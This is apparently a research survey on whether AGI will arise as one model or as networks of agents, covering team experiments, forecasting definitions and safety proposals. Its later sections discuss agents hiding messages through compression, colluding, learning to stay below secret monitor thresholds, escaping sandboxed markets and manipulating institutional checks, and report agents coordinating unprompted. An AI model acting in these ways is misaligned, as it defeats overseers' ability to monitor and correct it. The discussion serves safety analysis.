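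Wang and colleagues used copies of a single model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 12 long tasks that included speeding up programs for graphics chips, designing structures and writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A program scored every attempt. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and they compared three ways of using 100 agents: 100 lone agents, ten teams of ten or, on four tasks, one team of 100. In each case only the best result counted. Teams had no manager or fixed roles, but their members could read and write notes on a shared forum.

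Ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average across all 12. The largest gain was in proof writing, where the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. The small teams also beat the team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N attempts is

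μ + a(N) × σ

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation (how much scores vary) and a(N) grows slowly with N. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred. On a machine-learning task called Graph Node Classification, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of a hundred should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The higher average more than made up for having fewer attempts. A single team of 100 has only one attempt and gains nothing from variation.

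The forum seems to have raised the average because agents reported what they had tried and how well it worked, so others could build on successes and avoid failures. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying helps a small team but makes a large one settle on a single approach. It resembles cumulative culture on a very small scale, although the agents' weights never changed. METR reported that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated without being told to. A case like this can't show whether they achieved more than one agent would have with the same resources.

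On three tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work, and these teams did worse than lone agents. Centralised teams did succeed in finance, but the parts of a financial analysis can be named in advance. In an open-ended search, any agent's discovery may be useful to all the others, and they shouldn't have to wait for a manager to pass it on.

On Graph Node Classification, adding a second agent helped more than giving one agent extra time. Doubling a lone agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents that shared a forum for 6 hours each gained 5.4 points. The comparison is fair because both options used 12 agent-hours, but Wang and colleagues made it on only one task. They also had only 10 or 11 runs of teams of ten per task, so the figures for the best of ten teams depend heavily on one or two good runs.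 The method also needs an automatic scorer, which nobody has for most of what people do at work.

Other studies suggest that a team's composition matters as much as its size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members, though total use kept rising as teams grew. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway and D'souza (2026) found that a team of 17 agents running on different models scored within 1.4 points of a team of five strong agents at 70% lower cost. Cheap models were useful for planning but lowered the score when they wrote the code. This result supports Tomašev and colleagues' argument that businesses will mix cheap and expensive models, but the study compared teams with each other, not with a single agent.

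### Does the advantage shrink as models improve?

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to lower performance once a lone agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A good agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination still takes resources. The pattern is statistically significant, but the 45% threshold is imprecise because it depends on an estimated effect of team size that Kim and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. In their results, the best teams slightly outperformed lone agents on Workbench, where lone agents already scored 62.9%.

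*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* gives a more general account of when dividing work among agents helps. As a lone agent's context fills up during a long task, it makes more mistakes per step. A fresh agent starts with a clear context, but the work has to be handed over to it. Dividing the work therefore helps once a task is long enough, unless the lone agent's error rate levels off before its rise outweighs what is lost in a handoff. Models that handle long contexts better should benefit less from working in teams, unless they also become much better at handing work over.

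Tran and Kiela compared several versions of Gemini and found that newer models improved both the lone agent and the team, with the lone agent usually staying slightly ahead. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7 did. Developers who can wait for the next model may therefore gain more from it than from a team.

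The results of Wang and colleagues are more favourable to teams. They repeated the experiment with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On tasks that were easy for this model, lone agents soon reached the top score, so teams could add little, but on hard tasks teams still did clearly better. A team's advantage on any fixed test must shrink as lone agents approach a perfect score, so a smaller advantage doesn't show that teams are becoming useless. They may be useful for harder problems than before.

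The test for AGI, however, is fixed at human ability. If single models reach that level, teams may help mainly with problems beyond human ability, in line with the sequel claim. None of these studies tested teams of the strongest models available in September 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear how much teams add at that level.

### What copies of one model can show about necessity

Nearly all these teams consisted of copies of one model, or of models from one company, which limits what their successes can show. Ten copies with a forum have more working memory and more attempts than one copy in one session, but no knowledge or skill that the model lacks. If they solve a problem that a single session couldn't, the session was too small for the problem, but one copy may still be able to solve it given more sessions. A developer could have that copy work through each of the ten copies'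 parts in turn and keep notes, though this would take longer.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so the tests may underestimate what a more varied group could do, such as the specialists of Liao and colleagues or the mixed teams in the Hong-Page theorem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a small test with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The two models' mistakes were less alike than those of copies, but voting improved by only 0.3 points. This is weak evidence against diversity, because two small models trained on similar text don't differ much.

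The negative results are similarly limited. If a debate between agents does worse than a vote, that shows this kind of debate is a poor use of tokens, but it doesn't show how agents would do if they specialised over months or learned from one another by changing their weights. None of these experiments is evidence for or against the training claim, because every agent had finished training before it joined a team.

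In the experiments, whether a team is more efficient than a single agent depends on the task. Teams are a reasonable choice when the work divides into independent parts, or when a program can check the results and agents can build on one another's discoveries. Teams mostly waste tokens on questions that one agent can read and think through alone.

To support the composition claim, a network would have to do what no single system can, across most kinds of task. The proof-writing result comes closest, since a hundred separate attempts by the same model fell far short of the best team. Wang and colleagues also gave the task to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, each working alone. On average, one Sol agent beat one Qwen team of ten. For the price of five Sol agents, which scored 47.9 at best, eight Qwen teams scored 52.0. The teams were slightly better value, but the stronger model scored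 nearly as high working alone.

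## Can a society be told apart from a single system?

A single copy of a model can often play every role in a team, one after another. If this is always possible, there might be no difference in software between one system and many, and the collective and single-system routes to AGI might be the same.

### The equivalence argument

Any society of programs can also run as one program. If ten agents trade in a virtual market, for example, a single program can store the state of all ten, then work out each agent's next move and deliver its messages in turn. Given the same inputs, this program produces the same outputs as ten separate ones, and the method works for any number of agents. The universal intelligence measure depends only on behaviour, so both versions get the same score.

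*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves a narrower version for teams whose members all run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the sequence. One copy plays each role in turn, perhaps first the planner and then the coder. It produces the same conversations as the team, with the same probabilities, if three conditions hold:

- A tool always has the same effect when it gets the same input.
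- The choice of who acts next depends only on the conversation so far and the tools' results.
- The model chooses its words deterministically, or both versions use the same random numbers.

The proof is simple, because at every step both versions put the same question to the same model.

The paper also tested this with GPT-4o mini on six sets of coding, mathematics and reading questions. When one agent played all the roles in teams designed by the paper's own method, it did at least as well as the team on all six. With teams from an earlier method, the single agent did worse on four of the six, by at most 3.7 points. The single agent was usually cheaper because it didn't have to process the same text again for each role. On one set of reading questions, replacing the earlier method's team with a single agent cut the estimated cost from $1.44 to $0.53.

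The experiment differed from the proof in that the single agent could see the whole conversation, whereas the separate agents saw only what the team's program passed to them. To copy the team exactly, the single agent would have had to ignore whatever wasn't meant for its current role, so the divisions between the agents would still exist inside it.

### Why equal behaviour isn't enough

The usual reply to the equivalence argument is that two systems can behave identically even if one is harder to build or train. They can also differ in speed, since work that a thousand agents finish in a day would take one such agent almost three years to do in sequence.

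Training is a more important difference. Suppose two agents trade with each other and each learns from its own profit. Each has a reason to outwit the other, so both keep improving. If a developer merges them into one learner and rewards it for their joint profit, one side's gain cancels the other's loss, and the learner has no reason to get better at trading. To preserve the competition, the developer has to reward and update the two halves separately, so the merged program still contains two competitors.

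The number of programs is therefore a poor guide. It is more useful to ask how far the parts of a system are separate, and four criteria seem relevant:

- **Separate memory:** a part keeps information that the others can't read directly.
- **Separate goals:** a part can pursue something that harms another part or the whole.
- **Separate learning:** feedback can change one part and leave the others as they were.
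- **Limited communication:** the parts tell one another much less than they know.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats a system as a single agent if one decision-making unit does all the control and planning, even if that unit uses outside tools.

### Four borderline cases

| Case | Separate memory | Separate goals | Separate learning | Limited communication |
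|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model | No | No | Partly | No |
| A thousand copies with separate memories | Yes | Depends on whom they serve | Only in their notes | Yes |
| A model that starts and later absorbs helpers | Until it absorbs them | No | No | Yes |
| A debate distilled into one model | No | No | No | No |

In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert has its own parameters, and training adjusts an expert only when the router selects it. This is a little like separate learning, but every adjustment optimizes the same objective. The experts also store no private records, and their output goes straight back into the shared computation, so by these criteria the model is a single system.

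The thousand copies are harder to classify. Suppose one copy sells a car for its user and another buys it for someone else. The seller's copy has to hide the lowest price the seller will accept, so the two copies have different information and conflicting goals even though their weights are identical. If all thousand copies instead work for one company that can read all their memories, they are much closer to one system. How much the copies resemble a society therefore depends on how they are used. Even in the car sale, they don't learn fully separately, because the developer could retrain the model on one copy's experience and update every copy.

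The model with helpers, like the self-copying agents that Evans and colleagues imagine, changes from one agent to many and back. While the helpers work, they have separate memories and exchange only instructions and reports. But the original model sets their tasks and decides what to do with the results, so by the planning test the model and its helpers are still a single agent. That would change if the helpers could refuse tasks or pursue their own plans.

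Distillation means training one model to reproduce what another model or group of models can do. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) mainly used debates in which five copies of one large model read each other's reasoning and revised their own. They selected reasoning that reached the right answer, preferably after an agent had corrected a mistake in response to criticism. They then trained smaller models on this reasoning in three ways. The most reliable way also used a separate model to score each step of the smaller model's reasoning, and rewarded good steps.

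Across 120 experiments, distillation improved a single agent's performance by 4.8% on average, slightly less than holding the debate itself did. The average gain was 4–6% on the kind of task the agent had trained on, but only 1–3% on other kinds. Some of the gain may have come from learning from a larger model, since the main comparison didn't include agents that had learned from one large model working alone.

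The debaters can be different models. In *MAD-OPD* (2026), two teachers, which can differ in size, debate for two rounds and state their confidence. The student gives more weight to the more confident teacher.

Once trained, the student meets none of the four criteria, even though a group helped produce it. Distillation is therefore one way several agents could help build an AGI that is itself a single system.

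### Arguments inside one model's reasoning

A kind of debate can also arise in a model that nobody trained to debate. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They gave these two models and four ordinary ones 8,262 problems in subjects such as logic, mathematics and science. The ordinary models included DeepSeek-V3, which is closely related to R1, and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which is closely related to QwQ.

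Kim and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the reasoning and count four conversational behaviours:

- asking a question and then answering it
- moving to a different idea or approach
- expressing conflict, as in "Wait, that can't be right"
- reconciling conflicting views

After adjustment for the length of the reasoning, repeated questions and answers were 35 percentage points more common in R1's reasoning than in V3's, and 46 points more common in QwQ's than in Qwen's. R1 also showed more of these behaviours on harder problems.

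Gemini also estimated how many distinct perspectives each piece of reasoning contained. When R1 rewrote a sentence about throwing hatred into a fire, Gemini found seven, including one that objected when a new wording added an idea missing from the original. It found only one in V3's attempt. To check these estimates, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 transcripts of human debates and had Gemini estimate how many speakers each had. Its estimates closely followed the true numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this check doesn't show how many perspectives Gemini would find in the notes of one person who keeps changing her mind.

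### Amplifying the "Oh!"

To find out whether conversational behaviour improves reasoning, Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller model derived from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They selected feature 30939, which is active on words like "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation. About 66% of the contexts in which it was active were conversations. As the model wrote each token, they changed its internal activity in one layer:

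h′ = h + s × d

Here h is the layer's normal activity, d is the direction that represents the feature, and s is the strength of the change. A positive s amplifies the feature and a negative s suppresses it.

They tested the model on 1,024 problems from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model normally solved 27.1% of the problems. With s = 10 it solved 54.8%, and with s = −10 it solved 23.8%. A strength of 15 in either direction was too much and lowered accuracy.

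In one example, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without the intervention, it wrote a short solution that used numbers it hadn't been given, such as 2.5. With the feature amplified, it tried many combinations, repeatedly wrote "Wait" and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to play Countdown, rewarding it only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more common as it improved.

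In another experiment, some models were first trained on solutions written as conversations between two to four characters, and others on solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model trained on conversations reached about 38% accuracy, compared with 28% for the one trained on single-voice solutions. With Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and about 18%. It is unclear whether the advantage lasts, because the paper says in one place that the models trained on conversations reach a higher final accuracy and in another that the two groups eventually converge.

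### A conversation, or a model that checks its work?

Kim and colleagues think reasoning is social even within one model. A simpler reading is that the models have learned to check their work. Both readings explain why the behaviours appear without being directly rewarded, since useful arguments and useful checks both lead to more correct answers.

Kim and colleagues' definition of conflict makes it hard to tell a society from a single system. They count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, but someone adding up a restaurant bill alone might say the same thing. They also note that the small Qwen model began to write "we", which they interpret as two characters recognising that they are a group, though mathematicians who work alone often write "we" too.

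The intervention provides some evidence for the plainer reading. It added about 5.8 checks of the current result per solution, but only about 1.1 conflicts. Other conversational features were also typically much less useful than feature 30939. Amplifying a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than amplifying a random non-conversational one. If conversation itself were responsible for the doubling, we would expect a larger difference. The doubling also isn't adjusted for length, so some of it may come from trying more combinations.

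The comparison between conversations and single-voice solutions is better evidence for the social reading, because the problems and answers were the same. However, the characters in the sample conversation reach a wrong total and then recalculate, while the sample single-voice solution goes straight to the right answer. The models trained on conversations may have learned more about recovering from mistakes, so a better control would be a single-voice solution that makes and corrects the same mistakes. If training on conversations still worked better, having several voices would probably matter.

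Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, goes further, concluding that models have to simulate other perspectives, or even other minds, to solve hard problems. Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the reasoning models' advantage. Two of them also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, which makes more cautious claims. In the study's statistical model, social behaviour accounts for somewhat more than 20% of the effect on accuracy, and Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a group.

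It is one system by the four criteria, because all the perspectives can read the same text, use the same weights and work towards the same answer. They are parts of one mind, as in Minsky's society of mind.

### Mindplexes

The four criteria can give mixed results, as they do for the thousand copies. Goertzel's 2003 essay *Mindplexes* offers a way to grade such cases. It defines a mindplex as a collection of intelligent systems that constantly exchange large amounts of information. Each member controls itself and has its own "theater of consciousness", but the collection also has a powerful control system and a theater of its own. In the AI system Goertzel was designing, the theater was the set of items using most of the system's resources at a given time, so one can apply the idea without deciding whether a machine has experiences.

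According to Goertzel, the whole dominates its parts in a healthy human mind. In a social group, the individuals dominate, and the group thinks much more crudely than they do. In a mindplex, neither the whole nor its parts dominate, and both are very powerful.

Goertzel thought AIs could form mindplexes more easily than people because they could exchange pieces of their minds instead of sentences. But the meaning of an idea depends on its connections to other ideas, so an AI might have to send a copy of its entire mind to convey one thought exactly. His solution was a shared vocabulary on a central server. An AI could describe its thought using the shared concepts and add its own definitions where those didn't fit. If the server was a full mind with its own goals, it would influence how all the others thought, and the community would become a mindplex.

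We can grade the cases by which level dominates:

| Which level dominates | Cases |
|---|---|
| The whole, almost completely | Mixture-of-experts model, distilled debate, society of thought |
| The whole, though members briefly work alone | Model with helpers |
| Neither | None of these cases |
| The members | A thousand copies working for different people |

The thousand copies could become a mindplex if they gained a shared planner with goals of its own while each copy kept making its own decisions. Communication alone wouldn't be enough, since people also communicate and their groups are not mindplexes.

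### Which claims about necessity survive

If a society must consist of separate programs, the equivalence argument refutes the training claim, because a developer could run the whole society as one program. If any set of interacting parts counts as a society, the claim is almost trivially true, because even a mixture-of-experts model would qualify.

A more useful version of the claim is that no AI can become general unless it trains among other AIs that learn separately, have their own goals and share only part of what they know. It doesn't matter whether they run on one computer or a thousand. The equivalence argument doesn't refute this version, because merging the agents into one program doesn't remove the separation between them. But none of the borderline cases supports it. The debaters in AgentArk, for example, shared a task and had already finished learning.

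The composition claim, that the first AGI will be a network, could still be correct as a forecast. But a network of copies of one model can't be *necessary* for AGI. Under the conditions in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, one copy could play all the roles and keep their memories separate, though it might be too slow to be useful. The proof doesn't cover networks of different models. One program could contain all of those models, but it would still be a network inside. Whether one model could learn to do everything they do depends on training.

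Societies of thought also don't support Evans and colleagues' argument against a single AGI. If good reasoning requires a conversation, and one model can hold that conversation with itself, then the need for conversation is not a reason to build a second model.

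## What each route implies for forecasts and for safety

If AGI arrives as a network, it may come before any single model is general, and people may not notice at first. The route therefore affects how we should read forecasts of AGI and what developers and governments should guard against.

### Timing, speed and concentration

On the single-system route, the date of AGI depends on how quickly the best models improve. The patchwork hypothesis allows an earlier date, which also depends on how quickly businesses connect their agents. The training claim suggests a later date, because single models should stall below human level until someone trains AIs among other AIs. If Sutskever's conditional prediction holds, competence should then rise very quickly.

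Either route could bring a sudden jump, whether from a model that starts to improve its own design or from a better orchestrator.

Either route could concentrate power or spread it. Many companies could each build a complete AGI on the single-system route, while a few could own most of the network on the collective route. Tomašev and colleagues warn that those with the best systems for coordinating agents may gain a disproportionate economic advantage.

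### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated concentration on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and returned to it for years. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI might learn to improve itself, with each improvement making the next easier to find, and then overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He compared this with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission triggers slightly less than one further fission on average but grows exponentially if each triggers slightly more.

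Hanson also expected much faster growth. Farming and industry had each greatly sped up the world economy, and he thought machine intelligence might cut its doubling time from years to weeks or months. But he expected the growth to be widely shared, because most innovation consists of small improvements that people sell to one another or copy. He discussed an imaginary company whose tools all help to improve one another, which was similar to what Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, the developer of the computer mouse, had tried in the 1960s without leaving everyone else behind.

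Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson was about whether intelligence depends on a few deep insights or on a huge stock of knowledge and specialised tools. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero's success in 2017 favoured the first view. Hanson replied that one narrow game is weak evidence about how many tools a general mind needs. Language models give some support to both sides. One design handles a wide range of tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But it needs enormous amounts of human text, and several companies have built such models at about the same time, which fits Hanson's.

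The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky doesn't correspond neatly to the two routes. Each firm in Hanson's economy could own a single AGI, and Yudkowsky's runaway project could be a thousand agents in one data centre.

### What the forecasting questions count as AGI

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is an early version of the forecasting site's question on "weakly general" AI. It requires "a single unified software system" that can do four things:

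- pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by talking to it
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

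A second Metaculus question, on the first general AI system, has harder tests. A copy on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes the full text. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions. It must also average 90% on questions from many fields and solve 90% of a set of programming problems on the first try.

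Both questions require a unified system, one that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during a physical task or game. This requirement is meant to exclude a collection of sub-systems that each specialise in one of the tests.

A network might have one agent for exams, another for games and a third for conversation, with an orchestrator that assigns the work. It might pass all four of the easier tests and still not count, because it is a collection of specialized agents. But if the orchestrator could read the other agents' records and explain what they did, the network would meet the example of unity in the question's text. A model that starts copies of itself would have a stronger case, because each copy could attempt every task. If there is a dispute over the weak question, its author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

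A network that grew out of many companies' products would be even harder to score. The second question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the system's developers, or a committee vote, but such a network would have no single developer to make the statement. Tomašev and colleagues think it may also have no clear moment of arrival. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

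On 26 October 2026, Metaculus's median forecasts were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI. A year earlier, the median for the second question, Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was June 2033. These are best read as forecasts of the first *unified* AGI. If a patchwork comes first, people could be using it while both questions are still open. The medians also aren't evidence for the single-system route, because the questions largely exclude a patchwork.

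Metaculus forecasters also gave an 87% chance that the research group responsible for the first AGI will belong to a for-profit corporation, and an 11% chance that it will belong to a government project. Both questions are worded as if one group will be responsible.

Another median forecast puts the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after weak AGI. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI. One can't strictly add medians from different groups of forecasters, but superintelligence may come first here because the definition of general AI requires a robot to assemble a model Ferrari, and an AI could surpass people at research before a robot can do that. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition as too strict about robotics and too lenient about long projects and new scientific insights. It also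 says Metaculus may attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI differently, as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Neither criterion requires a unified system, so a network sold as one service could qualify, although the cost limit might exclude teams of agents that use a lot of tokens. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. The 20-year difference from Metaculus reflects different definitions and forecasters, so it doesn't indicate which route will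 come first.

### Collectives after AGI

Genewein and colleagues place large collectives of AGIs on the path from AGI to ASI. By their standard, an ASI should at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times as fast.

One human-level AGI would fall far short of this, but its developer could run many copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these multiply to about 11-fold growth a year, which they round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, developers could run ten billion instances of today's AI for every one they can run now. As Hutter had argued, extra instances don't make any individual more intelligent. But Genewein and colleagues find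 it hard to deny that millions or billions of AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to ASI.

The collective might be a market or something closer to a single organisation. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because people exchange information slowly, whereas an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much more, if anything, copies of one model can achieve together than separately. Human groups benefit from specialising as well as from working in parallel, but AI teams now benefit mainly from working in parallel, because their specialists are often one general model with different instructions.

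Genewein and colleagues also give examples of what current models lack for AGI, including much longer context, learning that continues after training, and practice at making decisions in interactive environments. Such environments could include other agents, but a society of AIs isn't among the examples. This is consistent with the sequel claim, that societies matter only after AGI exists.

### AI agents that do AI research

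AIs could also help build better AIs. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways this could happen: AIs could write better code and designs, produce knowledge that later AIs learn from, or divide work and use the resources this saves to enlarge the collective. Only the third way requires a collective.

Laboratories already use agents for AI research, but most figures on how much the agents do are self-reported. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

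OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

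These figures give the collective route little support. Many instances of a company's model working on the company's projects count as a team rather than a society under Lee and colleagues' conditions. Also, none of the figures compares a group with one instance given the same resources. The figures fit the single-system route somewhat better, because one model can apparently do many parts of a researcher's job. They also fit Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would speed up AI research. But two companies reported such progress in the same month, which looks more like Hanson's picture than one project leaving the rest behind.

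### Would a group of AGIs be safer?

Much work on AI safety assumes a single powerful system. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) compared such a system with a group of AGIs that can do the same amount of intellectual work. Each member is general by itself, so the group is not a patchwork of narrower systems. It could result from training many agents together or from copying one AGI.

Ngo thought a group might be easier to interpret because its members need a common language, while the parts of a single AGI may develop private ways of communicating. Developers could also limit how much the members send each other, forcing them to concentrate on what matters. Donald Hobson objected in the comments that agents with little bandwidth will compress their messages, and that perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it, so limiting bandwidth could make the messages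 harder to read. Requiring agents to write in ordinary language would help, but developers can also read a single model's written reasoning, so this is not a clear advantage for groups.

A group is also more flexible, since it can change its own rules for sharing information and settling disagreements. The parts of a single AGI fit together more rigidly, though probably more efficiently. Ngo compared this with people, who find it much easier to improve how they cooperate than to improve their brains. Hobson replied that many of the reasons brains are hard to modify don't apply to AIs. Even if Ngo is right, flexibility also has a drawback for safety, because a group that can easily reorganise itself may become more capable without anyone retraining it.

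A group may also be harder to retrain for new goals, because developers may not know which member caused a success or failure. An agent that tries a new skill may also disrupt the other agents' work at first, and the lower reward then trains it to stop trying.

Ngo expected a group to pursue goals less single-mindedly than a single AGI, since its members may want different things. But he noted that competition can push a group towards harm that no member intends. For example, competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

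In the comments, Ngo argued that weaker goal-directedness should make AGI safer if everything else stays the same, because extreme goal-directedness is an important part of the main argument that AGI is dangerous. Another commenter, Wei Dai, disagreed. He thought most kinds of AGI were probably unsafe, and that the few safe designs might well be strongly goal-directed. Ngo replied that most of Dai's arguments for other dangers had not yet received enough scrutiny to deserve much confidence. But everything else doesn't stay the same, because a group also differs from a single AGI in how easily developers can correct it. Ngo concluded that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the members. For a given training method, he thought it was much less clear whether one AGI or a group would be preferable.

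### Safeguards for agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for a market in which agents trade with one another:

- **Market design.** Agents work in a sandbox, an environment with controlled connections to the outside world. Each has an identity that nobody can forge, linked to a legal owner. Before a high-stakes task, an agent deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity becomes abnormal.
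- **Safety of each agent.** An agent has to meet standards for resisting manipulation and stopping on command before it may enter the market.
- **Monitoring.** Software looks for collusion and for sudden increases in what a group can do. Some thresholds stay secret, because agents might otherwise learn to remain just below them.
- **Regulation.** The law assigns liability for collective harm, much as it holds a company responsible for what its employees do together. Insurers charge more for riskier agents, and authorities limit how much computation and power one group can accumulate.

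Under one of the more specific measures, an agent that runs code might have to go through a monitored gateway to reach an agent with access to data. Another would charge agents a fee for adding material to a shared database. An agent whose material is 95% redundant would pay a lot, because redundant material makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI because regulators can observe transactions between agents, whereas a model's internal reasoning is opaque. This is plausible for agents that have to use the market's official channels. But the market is valuable only if it affects the outside world, and every connection to that world is a possible escape route. The number of transactions might also overwhelm the people who check them.

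The layers work well only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Suppose each of four layers misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. But if 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all four share, at least 5% get through. Shared weaknesses are likely if the traders, overseers and monitors all run on a few similar models.

Safety checks also cost money, so careless agents may undercut careful ones unless buyers pay extra for certification. The safeguards also need some central infrastructure, which a powerful company or the patchwork AGI itself might take control of. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures still need to be developed.

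### One superintelligence or many agents?

Evans and colleagues argue that the idea of a "monolithic singularity" leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". They think policymakers should focus instead on the rules and institutions that govern people and many AIs together.

They compare the usual way of training a model on human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that this can work for billions of agents. They propose giving agents defined roles instead, like those of judge, attorney and jury, which let a court keep working when different people fill them. AIs would also check one another. For example, a labour department's AI could look for discrimination in a company's hiring software.

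Such institutions could be useful however AGI arises. But courts work partly because no lawyer is vastly more intelligent than everyone else in the courtroom. An AI with that advantage might manipulate the others or find loopholes they couldn't see. The checks would also be weaker if the government's AI and the company's AI ran on the same model. Role-based institutions still depend on the safety of individual models.

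Evans and colleagues say only that single-system AGI *may* never exist, which is not enough reason to stop preparing for it. If it does arrive, a society that prepared only for networks could be helpless, whereas preparing for it unnecessarily would mainly waste money and effort. That waste could be considerable if it left networks unregulated, but many precautions apply to both single systems and networks. For example, testing a model for dangerous abilities is useful whether the model works alone or as one of a million agents.

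Tomašev and colleagues likewise want safeguards for networks of agents as well as for individual agents. They consider their proposals relevant even if the first AGI is a single system, since it may soon interact with others. The danger may also come from a group of agents within one company. Regulators who watched only markets between companies could have missed the OpenAI agents that METR found coordinating in July 2026, and so could developers who tested only one agent at a time.
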